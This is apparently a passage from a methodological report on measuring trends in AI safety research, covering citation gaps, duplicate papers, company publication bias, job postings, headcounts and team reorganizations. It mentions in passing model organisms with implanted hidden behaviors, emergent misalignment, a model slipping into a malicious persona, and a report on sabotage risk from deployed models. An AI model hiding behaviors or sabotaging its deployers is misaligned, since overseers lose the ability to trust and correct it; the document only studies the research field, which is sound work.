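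The remedy is to collect the posts too, code them by the same rules and report them as a separate series. Combining the two counts is unwise because a post can range from a few paragraphs to the equivalent of a long paper. When a post later becomes a paper, the analyst should link the two and count the work once, under the earlier date.

Citation counts can also miss forum posts. ETO defines an article as a work in a journal, preprint server or similar venue, and records a citation only when both works are in its database. If fifty papers cite the forum post *Simulators* and the post isn't in the database, ETO records none of those citations. Searching the full text of papers for the titles of well-known posts would recover many of them. This is feasible for a good part of the literature because ETO's sources include full text from arXiv and Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers.

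Citation totals also favor older papers, which have had longer to collect them. Safety articles average 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general, which shows that other researchers paid attention to the work but not that more effort went into it over time. For comparisons over time, an analyst can count only the citations each paper received in its first year, or rank each paper against others from the same year, as ETO does. Neither method works for posts whose citations are missing from the data.

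### Duplicate versions and split projects

One piece of research may appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. To find such duplicates, ETO compares titles, abstracts, reference lists and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). It treats two records as the same article if at least two of these match, or if one matches along with the year or the authors' surnames. It also matches records from the same year with nearly identical titles and abstracts. ETO then keeps the earliest date, whereas Silva and Oduro use the year of the conference. A preprint from late 2024 that a 2025 conference accepted therefore counts towards 2024 in ETO's data and 2025 in theirs. This one-year difference matters because the supposed shift took only three or four years.

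Matching versions of a paper by title alone risks counting the same paper twice. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the full text of 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 could not be found automatically because their titles had changed too much between the first and final versions. An analyst who combined both versions by title would have counted about one paper in twenty twice. The error might also favor one framing, because authors who revise a title may add a term that has become popular since they first submitted the paper.

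One project can produce several different papers, and removing duplicates doesn't correct for this. A team that trains a model to adopt a harmful persona might publish separate papers on the result, a benchmark based on it and the model's internal activity. Those three papers may represent one year of work by the same five people. An analyst can group papers that share most of their authors and the same models or data, then report the number of projects next to the number of papers. If the average project produced 1.2 papers in 2022 and 1.8 in 2026, the number of papers would grow by half even if the number of projects stayed the same.

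AI tools now make it easier to write another paper from the same experiment, which tends to raise paper counts, while arXiv's recent limit tends to lower them by giving some authors a reason to combine results. Counting the distinct people who write on a topic each year is less affected by either change, because five people who publish three papers together still count as five. But this method requires matching authors' names reliably, and it gives someone who helped with one experiment the same weight as someone who worked on the topic all year.

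## Using company publications and allowing for unpublished work

AI companies do a large part of safety research and decide how much of it to publish. A persona paper from Anthropic or Google DeepMind is public because someone chose to do the research and someone, often a different person, agreed to release it. When the number of such papers rises, the companies may be doing more of this research or releasing more of what they do. To learn what companies study, an analyst therefore has to estimate how much of their research they publish.

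### Two studies of company papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation, and it had to concern ways of developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They searched the websites by hand and used a program to find arXiv papers with certain safety terms in their titles. They then put each paper in the category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

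| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

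None of the study's eleven categories covers personas. The study puts Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, under human feedback, although the 2025 Shallow Review has a separate heading for model specs and constitutions. The category closest to maximizer-framed work is power-seeking, with three papers. The study therefore provides a thin baseline for maximizer-framed work and none for persona-framed work until someone recodes its papers, which is possible because the list is public.

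An early version of the study left out relevant arXiv papers because of a bug in the code. The corrected version dates from September 25, 2024, but the old one is still online, so anyone who reuses the figures should check which version they have.

Delaney and colleagues say a more serious limit is that the study leaves out unpublished research and research that companies share in forms other than papers. To allow for this, they considered how much each category of research would help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its products more useful. They concluded that companies had little reason to take up model organisms (models that show deception or other bad behavior in a simple form, for study), multi-agent safety or safety by design, and that these might progress slowly without outside funding.

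That forecast has proved wrong for model organisms at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has four entries from 2025 alone that use the term in the title or summary, and one from March 2026 that presents 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors. This suggests that incentives are a weak guide to a company's unpublished research, though one failed forecast doesn't discredit the method.

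*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covers more companies and a longer period. It started from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and found 1,178 on safety and reliability, or about 12%. The papers came from five companies (the three above, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which developers do before releasing a model. Attention to problems that arise after release, such as bias, declined.

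This result could mean that the companies lost interest in how their products behave in use, or that they kept studying it and published less. Comparing them with universities helps to rule out that everyone lost interest, but it can't show which of the two explanations is right. The uncertainty affects persona research too, because Strauss and colleagues list persuasive and addictive features among the neglected subjects, and a chatbot's personality could well be one of those features. The best evidence on it would be records of real conversations, which the companies hold. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to such data.

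### Where company research appears

A company can publish research as a conference paper, a preprint, an article on its main research page or a note on a specialist blog. It can also include the work in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards at its release, or in a report on an incident or a particular risk. In October 2025, for instance, Anthropic released a report on the risk of sabotage by its deployed models. Google DeepMind's safety researchers post much of their informal work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A count that covers only papers will miss most of this.

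The specialist blogs are the easiest of these outlets to misread because they are new. Anthropic describes its blog as a place for notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication. The index has 78 entries up to July 2026. The last column below follows the earlier vocabulary rule and counts entries with "persona", "character" or "personality" in the title or summary.

| Year | Entries | Entries with persona vocabulary |
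|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from April) | 5 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0 |
| 2025 | 37 | 1 |
| 2026 (to July) | 19 | 2 |

The index of Anthropic's alignment blog does not establish that the company's alignment research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025 and then turned toward personas. The index doesn't give the blog's opening date, and its entries for 2022 and 2023 are nearly all full papers, which the blog is not meant for. Short notes, such as instructions for repeating an experiment, become common only in late 2024. The blog probably opened around then, and someone added the older papers afterwards. If so, the early years include only work Anthropic thought worth a paper, while the later years also include minor results.

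Not all the entries are research. Those for 2025 include a call for fellowship applications, the announcement of a new team and the release of data from a paper that has its own entry. The persona column is based on only three entries. The blog's index also omits the work on persona vectors, one of the best-known persona results of 2025, although it lists *The Persona Selection Model*, which shares an author, Jack Lindsey.

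OpenAI opened its alignment blog on December 1, 2025, with an introduction and two technical posts. The introduction, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas that are too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a paper. It says the aim is to share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". Any count of OpenAI's public research that includes the blog should therefore rise from that month, even if the research itself doesn't change.

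A new outlet can also change the shares. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects every year, 20 of them persona-framed, and turns 40 into papers. Persona projects tend to be short, so only 6 of the papers are about personas. The company then starts a blog and releases 30 of the other projects there, 12 of them about personas.

| | All public items | Persona-framed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers only | 40 | 6 | 15% |
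| Papers and blog | 70 | 18 | 26% |

The research has not changed. The remedy is to keep a separate series for each outlet and to base claims about trends on outlets that existed throughout the period. Here the series for papers would stay at 15%, which would understate the true share of 20% every year but would not show a false trend. This only works if the company doesn't start using the blog for work it would once have published as papers, so the analyst should watch for a drop in papers when a blog opens.

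Counting system cards measures a company's release schedule, because their number depends on how many models it releases. It makes more sense to measure the fraction of a year's cards that include tests for a given problem, or how much of each card deals with it. Joint projects can cause double counting. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models at the same time, and an analyst should count the exercise once even if both companies wrote about it.

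### What companies hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report's main points, including that "strategic" papers about generative AI face a six-month embargo and that researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the work on transformers, the design behind today's language models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which covers the same report, the company blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad.

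DeepMind replied, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, that telling researchers early what they can publish avoids wasted effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. If researchers learn at the outset that they can't publish on a subject, some will choose another, and the drop in papers on the subject then reflects a real drop in work. If they do the research anyway but don't publish it, the drop is an artifact. The same policy can have both effects, in proportions that outsiders don't know.

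Review can also change how a paper reads. An older Reuters story by Dave and Dastin describes a "sensitive topics" review that Google added to its standard check for trade secrets. A senior manager told researchers writing a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Such an edit doesn't change the number of papers, but it may remove a sentence about harm from the abstract. Coders who classify papers by the threat stated in the abstract would then file the paper under ordinary product research.

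In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information from METR's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the redacted evidence. The report was about the pace of AI development, but much safety research draws on the same internal records and could be redacted for the same reason.

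Delaney and colleagues give several more reasons for withholding safety research. Attackers could learn how to get around a defense. Competitors or foreign governments could use a technique that makes models both safer and more capable. Sometimes nobody wants to take the trouble to write a paper. The risk of helping attackers affects some subjects far more than others, and Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability is fairly unproblematic to publish while some work on robustness is safer to keep private.

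Their own counts show how much this could matter. They found 19 papers on interpretability and 10 on robustness. Suppose, to use invented rates, that the companies published 80% of their interpretability projects and 40% of their robustness projects. They would then have done about 24 interpretability projects and 25 robustness projects, and the apparent two-to-one preference for interpretability would disappear.

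For persona-framed work, the direction of the bias is unclear. A study of why chatbots act like characters gives attackers little help and interests the public, so a company has reason to release it. But the exact method for producing a popular assistant's personality is a commercial asset, and a cautious reviewer might block a finding that the company's own product slips into a malicious persona. The published literature could therefore overrepresent general theories of personas relative to reports of failures in particular products.

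### How publication rates distort shares

The publication rate is the fraction of projects of a given kind whose results become public. If a company has 100 projects, 20 of them persona-framed, and publishes half of each kind, the public sees 10 persona papers and 40 others. The persona share of published papers is then 20%, the same as the true share. If the publication rate for persona work rises to 80% while everything else stays the same, the public sees 16 persona papers and 40 others, and the published share rises to 16 / 56, or 29%. An outsider would report that the share of persona work had grown by almost half, even though the company had started no new projects.

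In general, if *s* is the true share of persona projects, *p* their publication rate and *q* the rate for all other projects:

published share = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

The formula is easier to use with ratios. The ratio of persona papers to other papers equals the ratio of persona projects to other projects, multiplied by the relative publication rate, *p* / *q*. In the example, the ratio of projects is 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the relative publication rate is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. The ratio of papers is therefore 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, or 16 to 40.

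A company can therefore become more secretive without distorting the shares, as long as it cuts publication of every kind of work by the same proportion. A constant bias also distorts a trend very little. If persona work is always 1.6 times as likely to be published as other work, its published share is too high every year, but the ratio of persona papers to other papers grows by the same factor as the ratio of persona projects to other projects. A false trend requires the relative publication rate to change, which could happen when a company opens a blog, rewrites its review policy or decides that a subject has become good publicity.

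Delays cause a temporary version of the same problem. A company might publish ten papers a month, two of them about personas, and then put a six-month embargo on four of the other eight. For the first six months it would publish six papers a month, and the persona share would be 33%. The share would return to 20% once the delayed papers began to appear, and the figure for the full year would be 25% (24 of 96 papers). If the embargo covered the persona papers instead, they would disappear from the series and later return. Annual figures for DeepMind from around April 2025 need particular caution, because the reports about its embargo date from then.

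Combining papers from different companies creates another distortion. Suppose one company publishes 60 papers, 6 of them persona-framed, and another publishes 40, 16 of them persona-framed. The combined share is 22%. If the first company then publishes half as many papers of each kind, the combined share rises to 19 of 70, or 27%, although neither company's own share has changed. Each company should therefore have its own series, and an analyst who needs a combined figure can give each company a fixed weight.

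### Giving bounds when the rates are unknown

Turning the formula around gives the true share for any assumed relative publication rate *r* (that is, *p* / *q*):

true share = published share / (published share + *r* × (1 − published share))

Outsiders rarely know *r*, but they can calculate the answer for each value they consider plausible and report the range. In this invented example, persona-framed papers rise from 10% (5 of 50) in 2022 to 25% (25 of 100) in 2026.

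| Relative publication rate of persona work | True share, 2022 | True share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (half as likely to appear) | 18% | 40% |
| 1 (equally likely) | 10% | 25% |
| 2 (twice as likely) | 5% | 14% |

The share more than doubles along each row, so a constant bias within this range could not have produced the rise. But if persona work went from half as likely to appear as other work in 2022 to twice as likely in 2026, the true share fell from 18% to 14%. Because the ranges for the two years overlap, the analyst can't be certain that a shift took place without further information.

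The ratio of persona papers to others rose from 1:9 to 1:3, so the relative publication rate *r* would have to have tripled to explain the increase without any change in the mix of projects. Tripling seems unlikely if the company had the same outlets and review policy in both years, but it is quite possible if the company opened a blog for short notes in between and most persona work is short. An analyst who assumes that *r* at most doubled can conclude that the ratio of persona projects to others rose by at least half.

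Another method requires the total number of projects, but no assumption about which work the company prefers to publish. If a company had 200 projects and published 100, of which 25 were persona-framed, the lowest possible share is 25 / 200, or 12.5%, when none of the unpublished projects were persona-framed. The highest is 125 / 200, or 62.5%, when all of them were. The width of this range always equals the fraction of projects that are unpublished. If the company had published 160 of the 200, with 40 persona-framed, the range would have been 20% to 40%.

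Both methods depend on what counts as a project. Researchers drop many ideas after an afternoon, and counting those would make every publication rate very low. A sensible threshold might be one month of one person's time. Publication rates from two companies can't be compared if the companies use different thresholds.

### What companies disclose about their spending

Companies pay for research whether or not they publish it, so spending figures would include unpublished work, but few such figures exist. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements, including how companies allocate their computing power, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power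 Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's caution that the 6% figure does not directly represent the company's overall investment in safety, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. A safety team could make up a much larger share of the staff than 6%.

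One week is also too short to establish a typical level. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of computing power and a big training run then doubles all other use, the safety share falls to 3.1% even though the safety team is using as much as before. A series of weekly figures would be valuable, especially if Anthropic broke down the safety figure by subject. The current figure doesn't show how much went to personas.

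Anthropic made another large disclosure when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with American regulators on October 26, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research and development expense, but not to list safety research separately. The commercial details that have drawn attention are precise. For example, Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports nearly 2,000 customers that pay at least $1 million a year and computing commitments of $637 billion. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and none is a figure for safety research.

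The two also disagree about the filing's tone. Fried writes that Anthropic wants every investor to know that its product poses existential risks, whereas Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions such risks briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Since careful readers can differ this much over the same text, the wording of a prospectus is poor evidence of a company's priorities. Later amendments are worth checking for a breakdown of research spending, since the filing is preliminary and still lacks even a share price.

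Companies' grants to outside safety researchers are easier to find than their spending on internal safety work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, but describes OpenAI's internal investment in safety only as heavy.

### Disclosure that would narrow the bounds

Some documents come close to listing projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, archives goals set in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the company recorded the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. An analyst can estimate a rough publication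 rate by checking whether each goal led to a paper, a post or neither. The list is short and the company chooses what goes on it, so the rate for everyday research could be quite different.

Regular company reports would help measure trends. Anthropic intends to publish a public benefit report every year, and the assessment in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) opens with the technical problems of AI safety. If later editions keep the same headings, they will at least make a consistent series. Anthropic has also argued for legal requirements to publish system cards and frameworks for secure development. Such rules would produce comparable documents from every large developer, but these would describe safeguards and tests and could still omit research that never reached a product.

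Computing power may be the easiest thing to audit, because machines can log it automatically. Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) propose that companies record the type, user, model and processor-hours of every workload, and publish totals that auditors can check. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they mainly separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. If the log also recorded the research subject, it would show how much computing power went to each area of safety research.

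However, the precision Dean and Larsen expect may not be enough for that purpose. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That is small compared with the two-thirds of computing power that capabilities research uses in one of their examples. But if 6% means six percentage points, the error is as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported for July, and persona research would be only part of that share.

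Outside inspectors could examine unpublished work without revealing it. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measurements such as how it divides its computing power. METR has already shown that an inspector can publish a conclusion, state that a company removed some of the evidence, and describe in general terms what is missing. The same arrangement would work for a research portfolio, since an inspector could count projects by subject without describing any of them.

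Even a single number from such an inspector would help a lot. For the company with 200 projects and 25 persona papers, the true share of persona-framed projects could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%. If the inspector reported that 15 of the 100 unpublished projects were persona-framed, the share would be 40 of 200, or 20%, and competitors would learn almost nothing about the research itself.

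## Reading job postings, headcounts and team changes

Companies that keep their research private usually still have to advertise for people to do it, so a job posting can reveal a line of work before any paper appears. The posting normally names the team and describes the duties, but it shows only that the employer wants to hire. Measuring how many people do the work requires headcounts, and nearly all of those are outsiders' estimates.

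### Building a series from postings

The easiest place to start is the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. The listings are also available as a spreadsheet. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. The staff also got better at adding jobs, which may explain part of that rise. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours put AI governance at the top of its career rankings, so the staff may have been looking harder for those jobs. The board may also underrepresent new organizations, jobs outside the US and Britain, and large employers with too many vacancies to review.

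The board's rules also changed in July 2026, when 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). In a hypothetical board with 120 AI roles and 80 others, removing 40 of the others would raise AI's share from 60% to 75% without a single new AI job. An analyst who counts only the AI roles avoids this particular break in the data.

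A company's own careers page is better than a curated job board for following that company, because nobody has selected which jobs appear. The analyst has to save copies regularly, since postings disappear. Hannay (2026), who runs a specialized job board, measured how long 500 roles at AI companies stayed open. The median was 46 days overall, 19 for post-training roles and 41 for alignment and interpretability roles. The sample contains only roles that had closed, so it probably understates how long the slowest ones stay open.

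These differences affect any count of open jobs. If a company advertises ten post-training jobs and ten alignment jobs every month, and they stay open for 19 and 41 days respectively, about 6 post-training jobs and 14 alignment jobs will be open on any given day. Counting only the postings that are new since the last saved copy avoids this if the copies are frequent enough. A posting that is open for 19 days has only about a 63% chance of appearing in a monthly copy. If web archives hold monthly copies for 2023 and the analyst saved weekly ones in 2026, post-training jobs will seem to have grown by more than half. The analyst can correct for this by using only one copy a month in both years.

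Some postings are duplicates. OpenAI's agent personality job appears as both *Agent Post-Training, Personality* and *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, with the same description of the team. However, a shared description doesn't prove that two postings are for the same job. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Alignment* and *Researcher, Alignment* open with the same text but may well be separate vacancies. It is safer to merge postings only when the duties match too, and to mark the doubtful pairs.

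The analyst should record both the date a posting was last seen open and the date it was first seen closed. One investor's website dates OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) to May 12, 2026, and another investor's copy is marked as no longer accepting applications, so the job closed sometime between that date and the day the second copy was checked. Programs that check only whether a page still loads can miss a closure. For example, the address of what was apparently an alignment training job at OpenAI now leads to the company's general list of 785 vacancies.

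A job posting may close without anyone being hired, and an open one may not correspond to a vacancy. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* says that the team had filled its places for 2025 but was keeping the form open for future growth. A recruitment site later marked the form as filled.

### What four postings reveal about the work

Job titles and keywords are poor guides to what people will do. The three OpenAI postings in the table below all end with the company's standard statement that AI must be created with safety "at its core", so a search for "safety" would find all three. The analyst should delete such standard text before coding the duties by the same rules as for papers.

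| Posting | Department | Main duties | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, Alignment (OpenAI) | Alignment | Measuring risks, testing robustness, designing ways to supervise models | Safety |
| Personality and Model Behavior (OpenAI) | Post-training | Research on personality, models tailored to each user | Product |
| Agent Post-Training, Personality (OpenAI) | Agents | Making agents good collaborators, studying what keeps people using them | Mostly product |
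| Alignment Finetuning (Anthropic) | AI Research & Engineering | Training models for honesty, good character and harmlessness | Safety |

Three of the four postings use persona vocabulary, but only Anthropic's is clearly about safety. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting for Personality and Model Behavior is for someone "passionate about product-driven research". The agent posting is harder to classify. Its definition of personality is broad enough to include handling disagreement honestly, which overlaps with research on sycophancy, but the person hired will also study which behaviors lead to satisfaction and continued use. Those aims can conflict, since users may prefer an agent that agrees with them.

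Whether research goes into products also doesn't show whether a role counts as safety work. OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that both publishes its results and builds promising techniques into deployed models. At Anthropic, a product manager works with the Alignment Finetuning team to shape Claude's character. Excluding everyone whose work reaches a product might leave few safety staff to count at these companies.

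None of the four postings shows that a company has adopted the persona framing. A team can give a chatbot a pleasant personality, or train it to be honest, without believing that a learned character explains its behavior. Coders should record the persona vocabulary but leave the explanation field blank unless the job duties support an entry.

### From vacancies to staff

The number of people on a team changes according to a simple sum:

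change in staff = hires + transfers in − departures − transfers out

Job postings provide evidence about only the first of these terms. In the invented example below, three teams each start the year with 20 people, and the company fills every job it advertises.

| Team | Jobs advertised | Transfers in | Departures | Staff at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
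| C | 0 | 8 | 0 | 28 |

Job postings alone make A and B look the same and C look stagnant, although C grew as much as A. High turnover can even make a troubled team look like it is expanding.

The number of hires is also hard to infer from postings. The posting *Researcher, Alignment* is for "research engineers and research scientists", in the plural, so it may lead to several hires. Some hires involve no posting. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who want people with many years of experience, but these jobs may not be publicly advertised. Postings may therefore miss the appointment of a senior researcher who starts a new line of work and show only the junior staff hired afterwards.

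Job postings are best used for dating when a kind of work appeared, or for comparing one employer's advertised demand over time. Converting them into a number of researchers requires the employer's help.

### Estimating the size of the field

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the field's headcount directly. McAleese found organizations with Google searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated the full-time equivalents at each. The totals were about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from McAleese's estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022.

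The exact totals are less certain than they look. The rows of the technical table add up to 629, including organizations that had closed, but the total printed beneath them is 645. The table lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a reader from the center estimated 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a reader from that centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese also agreed with a concern that counting people at safety organizations misses academics and others who work on safety without using the name.

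Headcounts depend heavily on definitions. In 2023, the Shallow Review put roughly 1,000 people under prosaic alignment alone, far more than McAleese counted in the whole technical field two years later.

Another problem with the comparison with 2022 is that McAleese's 2025 list may include organizations that the 2022 estimate missed. Each table gives the year an organization was founded, so the middle row below includes only those that already existed in 2022, using their 2025 staff figures.

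| | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, estimated at the time | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2022, reconstructed from the 2025 tables | 386 | 294 | 43% |
| 2025, active organizations | 604 | 489 | 45% |

Comparing the two published estimates suggests a large shift toward governance and advocacy, but that shift almost disappears in the reconstruction (the middle row). The reconstruction is also biased, because it credits organizations in 2022 with people they hired later. The true figures probably lie between the first two rows, but the size of the portfolio shift depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

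The tables give little information about the two framings. They list four organizations under agent foundations. By the same reconstruction, the specialty had 17 of 386 technical staff in 2022 (4.4%) and 8 of 604 in 2025 (1.3%). The whole decline comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which McAleese lists with 10 people and as closed for technical work in 2024. Its theorists who continued their work elsewhere are counted only if they joined another listed organization.

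McAleese assigns each organization to a single category and has no category for persona-framed work. All 40 people in the estimate for Anthropic are therefore counted under interpretability, including whoever trains Claude's character. Moving Anthropic to another category would reduce interpretability from 20% of the technical field to 14%. Headcounts by organization can give a rough idea of the field's size, but showing how a large company divides its staff would require figures for its teams.

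### When a team appears or disappears

Taking those figures from team announcements can lead to double counting, as OpenAI's Superalignment team shows. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that, according to the team's co-leader Jan Leike, most of the previous alignment team had joined it. Adding the new team's members to the company's earlier safety staff would therefore count many of them twice.

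OpenAI also promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that nobody told the team how to calculate this. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 processors by July 2023. The team would have had 20,000 of them throughout on the first reading, and only 5,000 on the second. If OpenAI then expanded to a million processors, even 20,000 would be only 2% of the total.

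Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One disagreed with the others about the cause, saying the shortage began before the company's leadership crisis of November 2023. The 20% promise is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI divided its effort, and entering it in a table of safety spending would count a public commitment as research.

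In May 2024, after Leike and the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. A count of teams would show this research falling to zero in a single day. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives a better measure, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He said that about 30 people had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI, and about 16 were left by August. Some of them had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

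Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and had left in April, so the August figure presumably depends on what former colleagues told him. It still gives good reason to think that the work shrank by about half. This fits what 80,000 Hours reported about its job board in early 2025. It had seen fewer safety jobs at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, although its own judgments about which jobs to list could have contributed.

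The content of the work is harder to judge from these events. After the resignations, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theories for making future ones safe. This is direct evidence of an intended shift, but they were responding to public criticism. Tracing the 25 reassigned people through their later papers and job titles would show how many changed research topics.

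Personality research at OpenAI raises the opposite problem, because the team's current place in the company is clear but its history isn't. The Personality and Model Behavior posting lists post-training as the department and describes the team as part of a larger one called Personal AGI. Archived copies of earlier postings could show whether the team was previously in another part of the company and roughly when it moved. A move into post-training would bring its members closer to the people who train the company's products. It would not show that they had begun doing product work, since shaping a model's behavior already involved training. Showing that would require a difference between the duties listed before and after the move.

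Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether a team still exists. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the same person. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement. An analyst should record the dispute and leave the staff count unchanged until there is evidence that people left or changed their work.

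A reorganization can change how much influence safety staff have even when their work stays the same, and that change would not show up in counts of papers, people or projects. In 2026, OpenAI merged its safety staff into its research division to involve them in decisions about a model from the start. According to The Next Web, critics objected that safety staff who report to the research division have less power to delay a product.

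### Safety teams with a deadline

American companies now have a new reason to label employees as safety staff. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had promised to set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and to hire outside auditors, both by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

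As reported, the commitment sets no minimum team size and doesn't require new hires. A company could meet it by recruiting, by transferring researchers or by renaming a group that already tests its models. Any of the three would add safety titles at about the same time, so a jump in such titles around the end of 2026 will be weak evidence that more people are working on safety.

Renaming jobs could also distort each topic's share of safety research. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers, 5 of whom do persona-framed work, and then gives safety titles to 30 product testers. The persona share of its safety staff falls from 25% to 10%, although nobody has changed jobs. Monitoring a finished model is useful, but most of it probably isn't research, so the analyst should count it separately.

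Because the deadline is known in advance, anyone measuring the field can use copies of the six companies' careers pages and team descriptions from before December 31 as a baseline. If the duties in the new postings match those in the old ones, the companies have probably changed little besides the titles. Companies outside the agreement can serve as a comparison, because they face the same technical problems and the same competition for staff but have not promised to form a team.

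## Telling new work from relabelled work

Researchers can easily rename a project, so a rise in the number of persona-framed projects may include some that already existed under another description. To find out how many, an analyst has to read what the researchers did, which takes more reading than counting the projects does.

### Four kinds of change

A project newly labelled as persona research may be the same work under a new name, a reinterpretation of old work that leads to new predictions, an old method applied to a new question, or entirely new work. The table lists what to compare between the project and its closest predecessor.

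| | Methods | Data | Measured outcomes | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same work, new name | Same | Same kind | Same | Usually the same |
| Old work reinterpreted | Mostly the same | Old results plus a new test | At least one that the old account gave no reason to measure | Often different |
| Old method, new question | Same | New | New | Either |
| Wholly new work | New | New | New | Either |

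To check for relabelling, an analyst can delete the label from both projects' descriptions of their experiments. If a reader then can't tell which project came later, only the name has changed. By this test, the Shallow Review's change from "Eliciting model anomalies" to "Model psychopathology" was largely relabelling. The review's compilers chose the new name, so the analyst should also record who did the renaming.

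A reinterpretation needs a prediction that could have failed. The persona account of emergent misalignment explains the insecure-code results, but researchers had those results before Anthropic published *The Persona Selection Model*, so they don't count as new predictions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* did more than rename, because it added measurements of the model's internal activity.

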